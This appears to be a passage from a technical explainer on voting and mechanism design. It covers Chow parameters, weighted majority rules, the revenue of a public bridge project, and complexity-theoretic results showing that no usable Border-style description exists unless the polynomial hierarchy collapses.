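With three or more voters and three or more alternatives, the support-function test is still exact, but it requires checking an inequality for every choice of weights. Lang's thesis shows that the inequalities with weights −1, 0 and 1 remain necessary, so no voting rule can achieve a target that violates one of them. A target that satisfies them all may or may not be achievable.

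## Voters with different stakes: a set with no short description

The short list of inequalities for interchangeable voters covers only rules that treat all voters alike. If some voters care more than others about the outcome, a designer may want to give them more say. The rule then depends on who supports a, not only on how many do.

Gopalan and colleagues study a simple case of this kind, the Boolean public project. A town decides whether to build a bridge (a) or not (b). Each of n people is independently an a-type or a b-type with equal probability. Person i values the bridge at a publicly known stake s_i if they are an a-type and has no use for it if they are a b-type. Even with only two alternatives and two types, they show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the achievable set has no exact description that a designer could use.

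### Chow parameters

In the puzzle from the first section, an event has probability 1/2, and its probability given heads is the same number p for each of two fair coins. The largest possible p is 3/4. Another way to derive this limit also works for larger groups.

Let x_i be 1 if person i is an a-type and −1 if they are a b-type, and let q(x) be the probability that the town builds the bridge at profile x. The **Chow parameters** of the rule q are its average and its correlation with each person's type:

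c_0 = E[q(x)] and c_i = E[q(x) x_i] for each person i.

They take their name from C. K. Chow, who studied them in 1961 in work on switching circuits. Let Q_i(a) and Q_i(b) be the interim probabilities of a bridge for person i as an a-type and as a b-type. Then

Q_i(a) = c_0 + c_i and Q_i(b) = c_0 − c_i,

so the Chow parameters contain the same information as the reduced form. There are n + 1 of them instead of 2n interim probabilities, because the consistency condition makes the average of Q_i(a) and Q_i(b) the same for everyone. For three people, some examples are:

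| Rule | c_0 | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Person 1 decides | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Build if person 1 and at least one other want it | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Build if the number of a-types is odd | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the puzzle, c_0 is 1/2, and c_1 and c_2 both equal p − 1/2, where p is the target probability. The sum c_1 + c_2 is E[q(x)(x_1 + x_2)]. Since x_1 + x_2 is 2 at one of the four profiles, −2 at another and 0 at the other two, this sum is at most 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 under any rule. Hence 2(p − 1/2) ≤ 1/2, and p is at most 3/4.

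For two people, this argument leads to a complete description. Chow parameters are achievable exactly when the four interim probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and

|c_1| + |c_2| ≤ 1/2.

These conditions enclose a solid with twelve sides and fourteen corners. Each further person adds a dimension to the set.

### Weighted majorities at the corners

To find the corners for any number of people, choose weights w_0, w_1, …, w_n and give the bridge the score

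w_0 + w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n

at each profile. For every rule, the weighted sum of its Chow parameters, w_0 c_0 + w_1 c_1 + … + w_n c_n, equals the average of q(x) times the score. As in the support-function test, the best rule therefore builds wherever the score is positive and refuses wherever it is negative.

A rule of this form is a **weighted majority rule**. Each person's vote counts with weight w_i for or against the bridge, and w_0 shifts the quota. In the UN Security Council, for example, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. If nobody abstains, this is a weighted majority rule in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each other member has 1, and the quota is 39. Weights can be negative, in which case a person's support counts against the bridge, as in minority rule.

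Gopalan and colleagues prove that the corners of the achievable set are exactly the Chow parameters of the weighted majority rules. If the score is not zero at any profile, one rule has a higher weighted sum than every other rule. Its Chow parameters are therefore a corner, and no other rule has the same parameters.

Conversely, every corner is the only best point for some weights. If the score for those weights were zero at some profile, a rule that builds there and an otherwise identical rule that doesn't would both be best. They would differ in c_0, the overall chance of a bridge, so there would be two best points. The score is therefore never zero, and a weighted majority rule produces the corner.

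The uniqueness part is Chow's theorem from 1961. If types are independent and equally likely, only the current Security Council rule gives the fifteen members their current interim probabilities. By contrast, the four-voter rule in the previous section is not a weighted majority, and other rules have the same reduced form.

The number of corners grows quickly:

| People | Rules that never randomise | Corners |
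|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 |

For five interchangeable voters, the set has only twelve corners. But a set with many corners can have a short description. A cube in thirty dimensions has more than a billion corners but only sixty sides. A long list of inequalities can also be useful, as Border's theorem for auctions shows. The public project is difficult because the right side of each inequality is the average of the positive part of the score over all 2^n profiles. The revenue from a bridge is one such average.

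### What a bridge can earn

Suppose the town wants to raise as much money as possible from the bridge. People can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and they will lie if it pays on average. A b-type gets nothing from the bridge and so will not accept a positive average payment. An a-type can pretend to be a b-type, which saves the payment but lowers the chance of a bridge from Q_i(a) to Q_i(b). The town can therefore charge an a-type at most

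s_i × (Q_i(a) − Q_i(b))

on average. Half the time, person i is a b-type and pays nothing, so their expected payment is s_i c_i. The total is the weighted sum of Chow parameters with the stakes as weights, and the best rule builds the bridge when the a-types' stakes add up to more than the b-types'. Since the score s_1 x_1 + … + s_n x_n is as likely to take any value as its negative, the best revenue is

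E|±s_1 ± s_2 … ± s_n| / 2,

where each sign is plus or minus with equal probability. Mathematicians call the expected value in this formula the Khintchine constant of the stakes.

For three people, the table compares two rules with the best revenue:

| Stakes | Simple majority | Person 1 decides | Best revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

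With stakes of 3, 1 and 1, person 1 outweighs the other two combined. Under the best rule, person 1 decides and pays 3 whenever they want the bridge, which happens half the time. The other two pay nothing, because their types do not affect the decision.

The town can run the best rule without knowing any probabilities. It adds up the stakes on each side, builds if the supporters' total is larger, and charges a supporter their full stake only if the bridge would have failed without their support. With three stakes of 1, two supporters pay 1 each, and three supporters pay nothing. Exactly two people want the bridge with probability 3/8, so the average revenue is 3/8 × 2 = 0.75. The rule is strategy-proof because a supporter who pays is no worse off than if they had concealed their support, and a b-type who claimed to want the bridge would either change nothing or cause it to be built and have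 to pay.

This rule is good for revenue but not for the town's residents. The model ignores construction costs, so always building the bridge would maximize total benefit, but then nobody would have a reason to pay. For 101 people with a stake of 1 each, supporters' combined value for the bridge averages 50.5, but the maximum revenue is about 4, because a single vote is decisive only about 8% of the time.

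### Counting equal splits

With stakes of 2, 1 and 1, the supporters' and opponents' stakes balance at two of the eight profiles, those with person 1 on one side and the other two on the other. Counting the profiles at which a list of stakes balances is the counting version of the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum.

Gopalan and colleagues show that anyone who can compute the best revenue exactly can also count these splits. Doubling the stakes to 4, 2 and 2 doubles the best revenue from 1 to 2. The difference between the two sides of this group is then always even, so a fourth person with a stake of 1 is decisive only when the others balance exactly, which happens with probability 1/4. The fourth person is an a-type half the time, so they pay 1 with probability 1/8. The expected payments of the other three still add up to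 2, because profiles where their stakes balance contribute nothing to that total. The best revenue therefore rises from 2 to 2.125.

The increase of 1/8 is half the chance that the original stakes balance, so that chance is 1/4. Multiplying it by the eight profiles gives 2, the number of balanced profiles. The same steps work for any list of whole numbers, so two exact revenue calculations are enough to count the balanced profiles.

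This is not a problem for small stakes. If 100 people each have a stake of up to 1,000 whole euros, the difference between the two sides is between −100,000 and 100,000. A computer can tabulate the probability of each difference by adding one person at a time. The method becomes impractical when the stakes have about as many digits as there are people, because the table has too many entries.

Any list of inequalities that describes the achievable set must include such large numbers. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) reports Johan Håstad's result that some weighted majority rules need whole-number weights that grow faster than exponentially with the number of voters. If every inequality had small weights, adding n + 1 of the inequalities that meet at a corner would give small weights for that corner's rule, which would contradict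 Håstad's result.

### Why no usable list exists

The argument below uses terms from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the problem's description. Work is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

- *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can these stakes balance?" is in NP, because a split that balances is such a proof.
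- *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a proof.
- An *NP oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. *P^NP* is the class of problems that a computer with this device can solve in polynomial time.
- *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that ask how many such proofs there are. "At how many profiles do these stakes balance?" is in #P. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

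Any achievable set with finitely many corners has a finite list of inequalities, so the existence of a list is not enough. What makes Border's list useful is that one can tell whether an inequality belongs to it. The coefficients identify the distinguished types, and from these one can compute the right side. Gopalan and colleagues define a **generalized Border's theorem** for a class of design problems by three conditions on the list of inequalities:

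1. The solutions of the inequalities are exactly the achievable interim probabilities.
2. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether a given inequality is on the list.
3. Each inequality is short enough to write down and check in polynomial time.

The list may be exponentially long. Gopalan and colleagues deliberately made the definition permissive, because ruling out such a weak theorem also rules out any stronger one.

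Suppose that a generalized Border's theorem holds for the bridge. Then any target that is not achievable violates some inequality on the list, and this inequality is a short proof that the target is not achievable. A computer can check that the inequality is on the list and that the target violates it. Deciding whether a target is achievable is therefore in coNP, and an NP oracle can do it by reporting whether such a proof exists.

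The oracle is then enough to find the best revenue. Revenue is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, so finding its maximum means maximising a linear function over a convex set. The ellipsoid method can do this by asking a polynomial number of times whether a given point is in the set, if it starts from a point known to be in the set, such as that of a rule that ignores the types. It repeatedly shrinks a region that must contain the best point. Because the inequalities are short, the coordinates of the corners cannot have too many digits, so a close enough approximation determines the exact answer. The best revenue would therefore be computable in P^NP.

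But computing the best revenue is #P-hard, because it allows one to count balanced profiles. This counting would then also be possible in P^NP, and by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, the **polynomial hierarchy** would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with NP and allows more and more alternation between "there is" and "for all". A problem in NP is to decide whether a solution exists. A problem at the next level might be to decide whether there is a first move such that some condition holds for every reply, and each further level adds another move. A collapse would mean that, from some point on, further alternations never make a problem harder. Here the whole hierarchy would shrink to P^NP.

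Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P is different from NP, since the hierarchy collapses completely if they are equal. Gopalan and colleagues therefore have a conditional result, that the bridge has no generalized Border's theorem unless the hierarchy collapses.

The same steps show that testing whether given probabilities are achievable is #P-hard too. If a fast method could do this, the ellipsoid method could use it to find the best revenue. The puzzle with two coins is easy, but with many coins it becomes as hard as counting. Roughgarden gives a shorter version of the argument that starts from the knapsack problem of counting the ways to pack items without exceeding a weight limit.

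Extra variables do not help with the bridge either. *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* (2011) shows that, in an auction of one object, they can reduce Border's exponentially long list to roughly the square of the number of combinations of bidder and type. For ten bidders with five types each, that is about 2,500 inequalities instead of 2^50. The same hardness result rules out a description of this kind that a computer could write down quickly for the bridge, because linear programming could then find the best revenue.

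Similar results hold outside public decisions. Gopalan and colleagues prove them for auctions in which each bidder wants a particular pair of items, and for auctions of several different items in which each bidder wants only one. They also consider a seller who can serve any set of links in a network that does not form a loop. The hard problem there is to compute the average number of links the seller can serve when each bidder wants their link with probability 1/2. Adding a link between two places raises this average by half the chance that the links already wanted do not connect them, and computing that chance is #P-hard. The new link plays the same role as the fourth person in the bridge example. Exact results do exist for auctions of several identical items in which each bidder wants one, and for auctions of different items with no limit on how many a bidder can get.

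### Why interchangeable voters are different

Lang and Mishra discuss the apparent conflict between the negative result and their 2(n + 1) inequalities. The negative result allows rules that treat voters differently, which take 2^n numbers to describe, whereas a symmetric rule takes only n + 1.

Symmetry also makes the limits easy to compute. If every person has the same weight, the score depends only on the number of a-types, so its average is a sum of n + 1 terms. The balanced profiles are easy to count because the two sides balance exactly when they have the same number of people.

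If types are independent and equally likely, the targets that give every voter the same probabilities form the two-dimensional slice of the (n + 1)-dimensional set of Chow parameters where c_1 to c_n are all equal. Lang and Mishra describe this slice exactly, because symmetric rules can produce every achievable target on it. Their inequalities give no information about which targets off the slice are achievable.

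Between these extremes are groups with a few kinds of voter. A Security Council rule that treats all permanent members alike and all elected members alike needs one number for each combination of yes-vote counts from the two groups, or 6 × 11 = 66 numbers instead of 32,768. With a fixed number of kinds, the number of values grows only polynomially with the number of voters, and linear programming can test any target. The hard cases need many voters whose weights all differ.

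### Approximate descriptions

The hardness result concerns exact numbers, but a good estimate of the revenue is easy to find. By Khintchine's inequality, the best revenue lies between 0.35 and 0.5 times the square root of the sum of the squared stakes. For stakes of 3, 1 and 1, these limits are 1.17 and 1.66, and the true value is 1.5. A computer can get closer by drawing profiles at random and averaging the difference between the two sides. After 10,000 draws, the typical error is at most 1% of the revenue, however many people there are. Such an estimate is too coarse to count equal splits. If fifty stakes have only one equal split, the fifty-first person adds just 2^−50 to the revenue, about a millionth of a billionth.

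Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2012), in *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, use sampling to approximate the entire achievable set. Their model allows any restriction on who can receive which items together. In one of their examples, the items are bridges, and the seller must provide each bridge to everyone or to no one. They draw a polynomial number of profiles from the prior and replace the prior with a uniform distribution over the sample. The right side of each inequality is then an average over the sample instead of over all profiles, so a computer can test a target exactly for the new prior.

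The sample may miss a very rare type and so give no information about that type's interim probabilities. Cai and colleagues therefore draw additional profiles for each type of each person, with that type held fixed. The designer also chooses a rule after seeing the sample, and could choose one that works well only on the sampled profiles. To address this, Cai and colleagues show that it is enough to consider weights with a limited number of digits. There are finitely many such weights, and a sample of polynomial size is very likely to be accurate for all the corresponding rules at once.

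With high probability, every achievable point under one prior is then within ε of an achievable point under the other in every coordinate. The method doesn't contradict the hardness result because the amount of computation grows polynomially with 1/ε, and detecting a single equal split among fifty stakes would require an ε of about 2^−50.

For independent bidders with values between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues use this approximation to design a mechanism whose revenue is within ε of the maximum. Truth-telling is only approximately optimal in this mechanism, since a bidder may be able to gain up to ε by lying. The approximation may also misclassify targets close to the boundary of the achievable set. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that, for most of the settings Cai and colleagues consider, such an approximation is the best possible unless the hierarchy collapses.

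Cai and colleagues also prove that a lottery over scoring rules can produce any achievable reduced form. Each rule turns people's types into scores and chooses the permitted outcome with the highest total. For a single bridge, these are the weighted majority rules. Since there are n + 1 Chow parameters, a lottery over at most n + 2 of them is enough. With thirty people, a designer could in principle replace any rule, which may need a billion numbers, with a lottery over 32 weighted majorities, though finding the exact weights is hard.

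### From influence to weights

A designer may choose how much influence each voter should have and then look for weights that produce it. For a weighted majority with positive weights, twice c_i is the chance that voter i casts the deciding vote. By Chow's theorem, these chances and c_0 together determine the rule, but the theorem's proof gives no method for finding the weights.

De and colleagues give an algorithm that takes good estimates of the Chow parameters of an unknown weighted majority rule and computes weights for a rule that agrees with it on all but a small share of profiles. For a fixed share, the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of voters.

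The method relies on a more robust version of Chow's theorem. If a rule's Chow parameters are close to those of a weighted majority, the rule must also be close to that weighted majority, although the bound on the distance between the rules is much weaker than the bound on the distance between their parameters. No similar result holds away from the corners. For example, the odd-number rule and its reverse have identical Chow parameters but choose opposite outcomes at every profile.

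As an intermediate step, De and colleagues construct a randomised rule that converts the weighted sum of the votes into a probability, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For three voters, letting a randomly chosen voter decide is a rule of this form, since it chooses a with probability 1/2 + (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/6. Given estimates of the Chow parameters of any rule that never randomises, the algorithm finds a rule of this form with almost the same parameters, so the original rule doesn't need to be a weighted majority if the designer can tolerate small errors.

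*Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the designer knows only some voters' Chow parameters and looks for a weighted majority that approximately matches them.
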